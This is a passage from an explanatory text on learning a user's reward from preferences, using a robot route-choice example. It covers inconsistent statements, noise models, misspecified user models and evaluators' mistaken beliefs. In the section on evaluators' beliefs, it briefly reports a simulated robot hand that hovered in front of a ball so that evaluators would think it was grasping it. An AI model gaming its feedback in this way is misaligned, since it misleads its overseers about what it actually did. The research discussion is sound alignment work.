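| Withdraw "safety at least as much as speed" | A triangle | A |
| Withdraw "speed at least twice as much as quietness" | A triangle | B |
| Withdraw "quietness at least as much as safety" | The original triangle | B |
| Allow the smallest total violation | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | C |

Withdrawing statements can restore consistency, but Salo and Hämäläinen warn that it may undermine the analysis. Withdrawing some statements suggests that those answers were wrong, without giving any assurance that the rest were right. A program can find the smallest number of statements to withdraw, but in this example withdrawing any one of the three restores consistency, and the robot could then take its most dangerous route.

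Showing people what their earlier answers imply prevents them from contradicting themselves by accident, but the analyst has to work out those implications for anything the person might want to say next. If the person still insists on a new statement that conflicts with earlier ones, it can be hard to tell which earlier one to change. Narrow statements settle more comparisons than broad ones, which may settle little, but they also conflict more often.

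Allowing slack means letting the weights violate each constraint by some amount, then minimising the total violation. For the robot, the smallest total is 0.2, all of it on the statement about quietness and safety. Only one weight vector achieves this total, so the contradictory answers give a more precise result than the consistent ones did. The slack is more useful for deciding which statement to ask about again than for choosing the weights.

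A noise model such as Bradley–Terry never leaves the set empty, because it allows for any answer to be a mistake. It can still help show that the features are wrong. If the user picked F over E ten times and G over H ten times, the best linear reward would give each answer a probability of one half, and all 20 together a probability of about one in a million. With β = 10, the reward with capped safety gives them a probability of about one in 1,400, roughly 700 times as high. The robot can make this comparison only if someone has thought of capping safety.

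### A wrong model of the user

All methods that learn from behaviour assume some link between what people want and what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two problems with this approach. The first is partial identifiability, where several reward functions explain the same behaviour, so the set is wide but still contains the right one. The second is misspecification, where the assumed link is wrong and the robot may rule out the right reward function.

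Researchers have derived exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate. They also cite earlier work showing that inaccurate models of people can cause large errors, and that more accurate models reduce those errors. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour does not solve the problem, because degenerate explanations can also fit that behaviour.

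Suppose the robot's user has the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and always picks B because they don't know that C exists. A robot that assumes they considered every route infers that B is at least as good as C and limits the weight on speed to at most 0.375. It then reports that taking B causes no regret, although the user loses 0.10 on every trip. If the robot allows that the user may never have considered C, it learns only that B is at least as good as A, which it already knew. Keeping the wider set prevents the error, but the robot must ask at least one more question to learn that the user would prefer C.

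People can also misjudge the options they do consider. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball because the evaluators thought it was grasping it. They propose interpreting feedback by what the evaluator believed had happened. If β(a) and β(b) are the feature scores the user believes two routes have, choosing a means that

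w·(β(a) − β(b)) ≥ 0

Suppose the user has weights of (0.2, 0.8, 0) and thinks C's safety score is 0.9 when it is really 0.7. They choose C, which they value at 0.88, over B, which they value at 0.86. If the robot interprets this choice using the real scores, it will rule out the user's weights. If it allows for the user believing that C's safety score is anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, it will keep those weights.

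Lang and Forré prove a more general version of this idea. A designer who doesn't know exactly what the evaluator believes can use a broader model that covers the true one, as long as the feedback still determines the value of every trajectory. They suggest building such models from existing AI systems but do not test this.

The user might also confuse a means with an end, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian crossing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for a simple example that if people judge states by what they lead to, a standard method learns a mixture of immediate reward and long-run value. Even a slight mixture can produce a policy that performs very badly under the true reward.

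Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Expectation Alignment* that when people misunderstand how a system works, there may be no true reward function to recover. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward the supervisor thinks will work makes the robot press the wrong switch, because the rewards are for pressing the switches. A reward for reaching the safe state would work whichever switch leads there, which is a good reason to define features by outcomes instead of actions.

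Their method starts with a wide set of possible expectations. It uses the person's model of the world to list the states that every optimal policy visits, which might be goals, and the states that no optimal policy visits, which might be forbidden. It then looks for a policy that satisfies the whole list in the real world. If no such policy exists, slack variables show which expectations conflict, and the program asks the person about those states.

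On simulated grids of up to 144 cells, Mechergui and Sreedharan's program asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the task, and finished in under four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design that asked no questions broke an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations, but it skipped the inference over reward functions, so this was a weak test of the original. An earlier method based on minimax regret failed to finish any task in 30 minutes. The program also received a correct copy of the person's mistaken beliefs and error-free answers to its questions. Without that copy, its list could leave out a state the person wanted the robot to avoid, and the program would never ask about that state.
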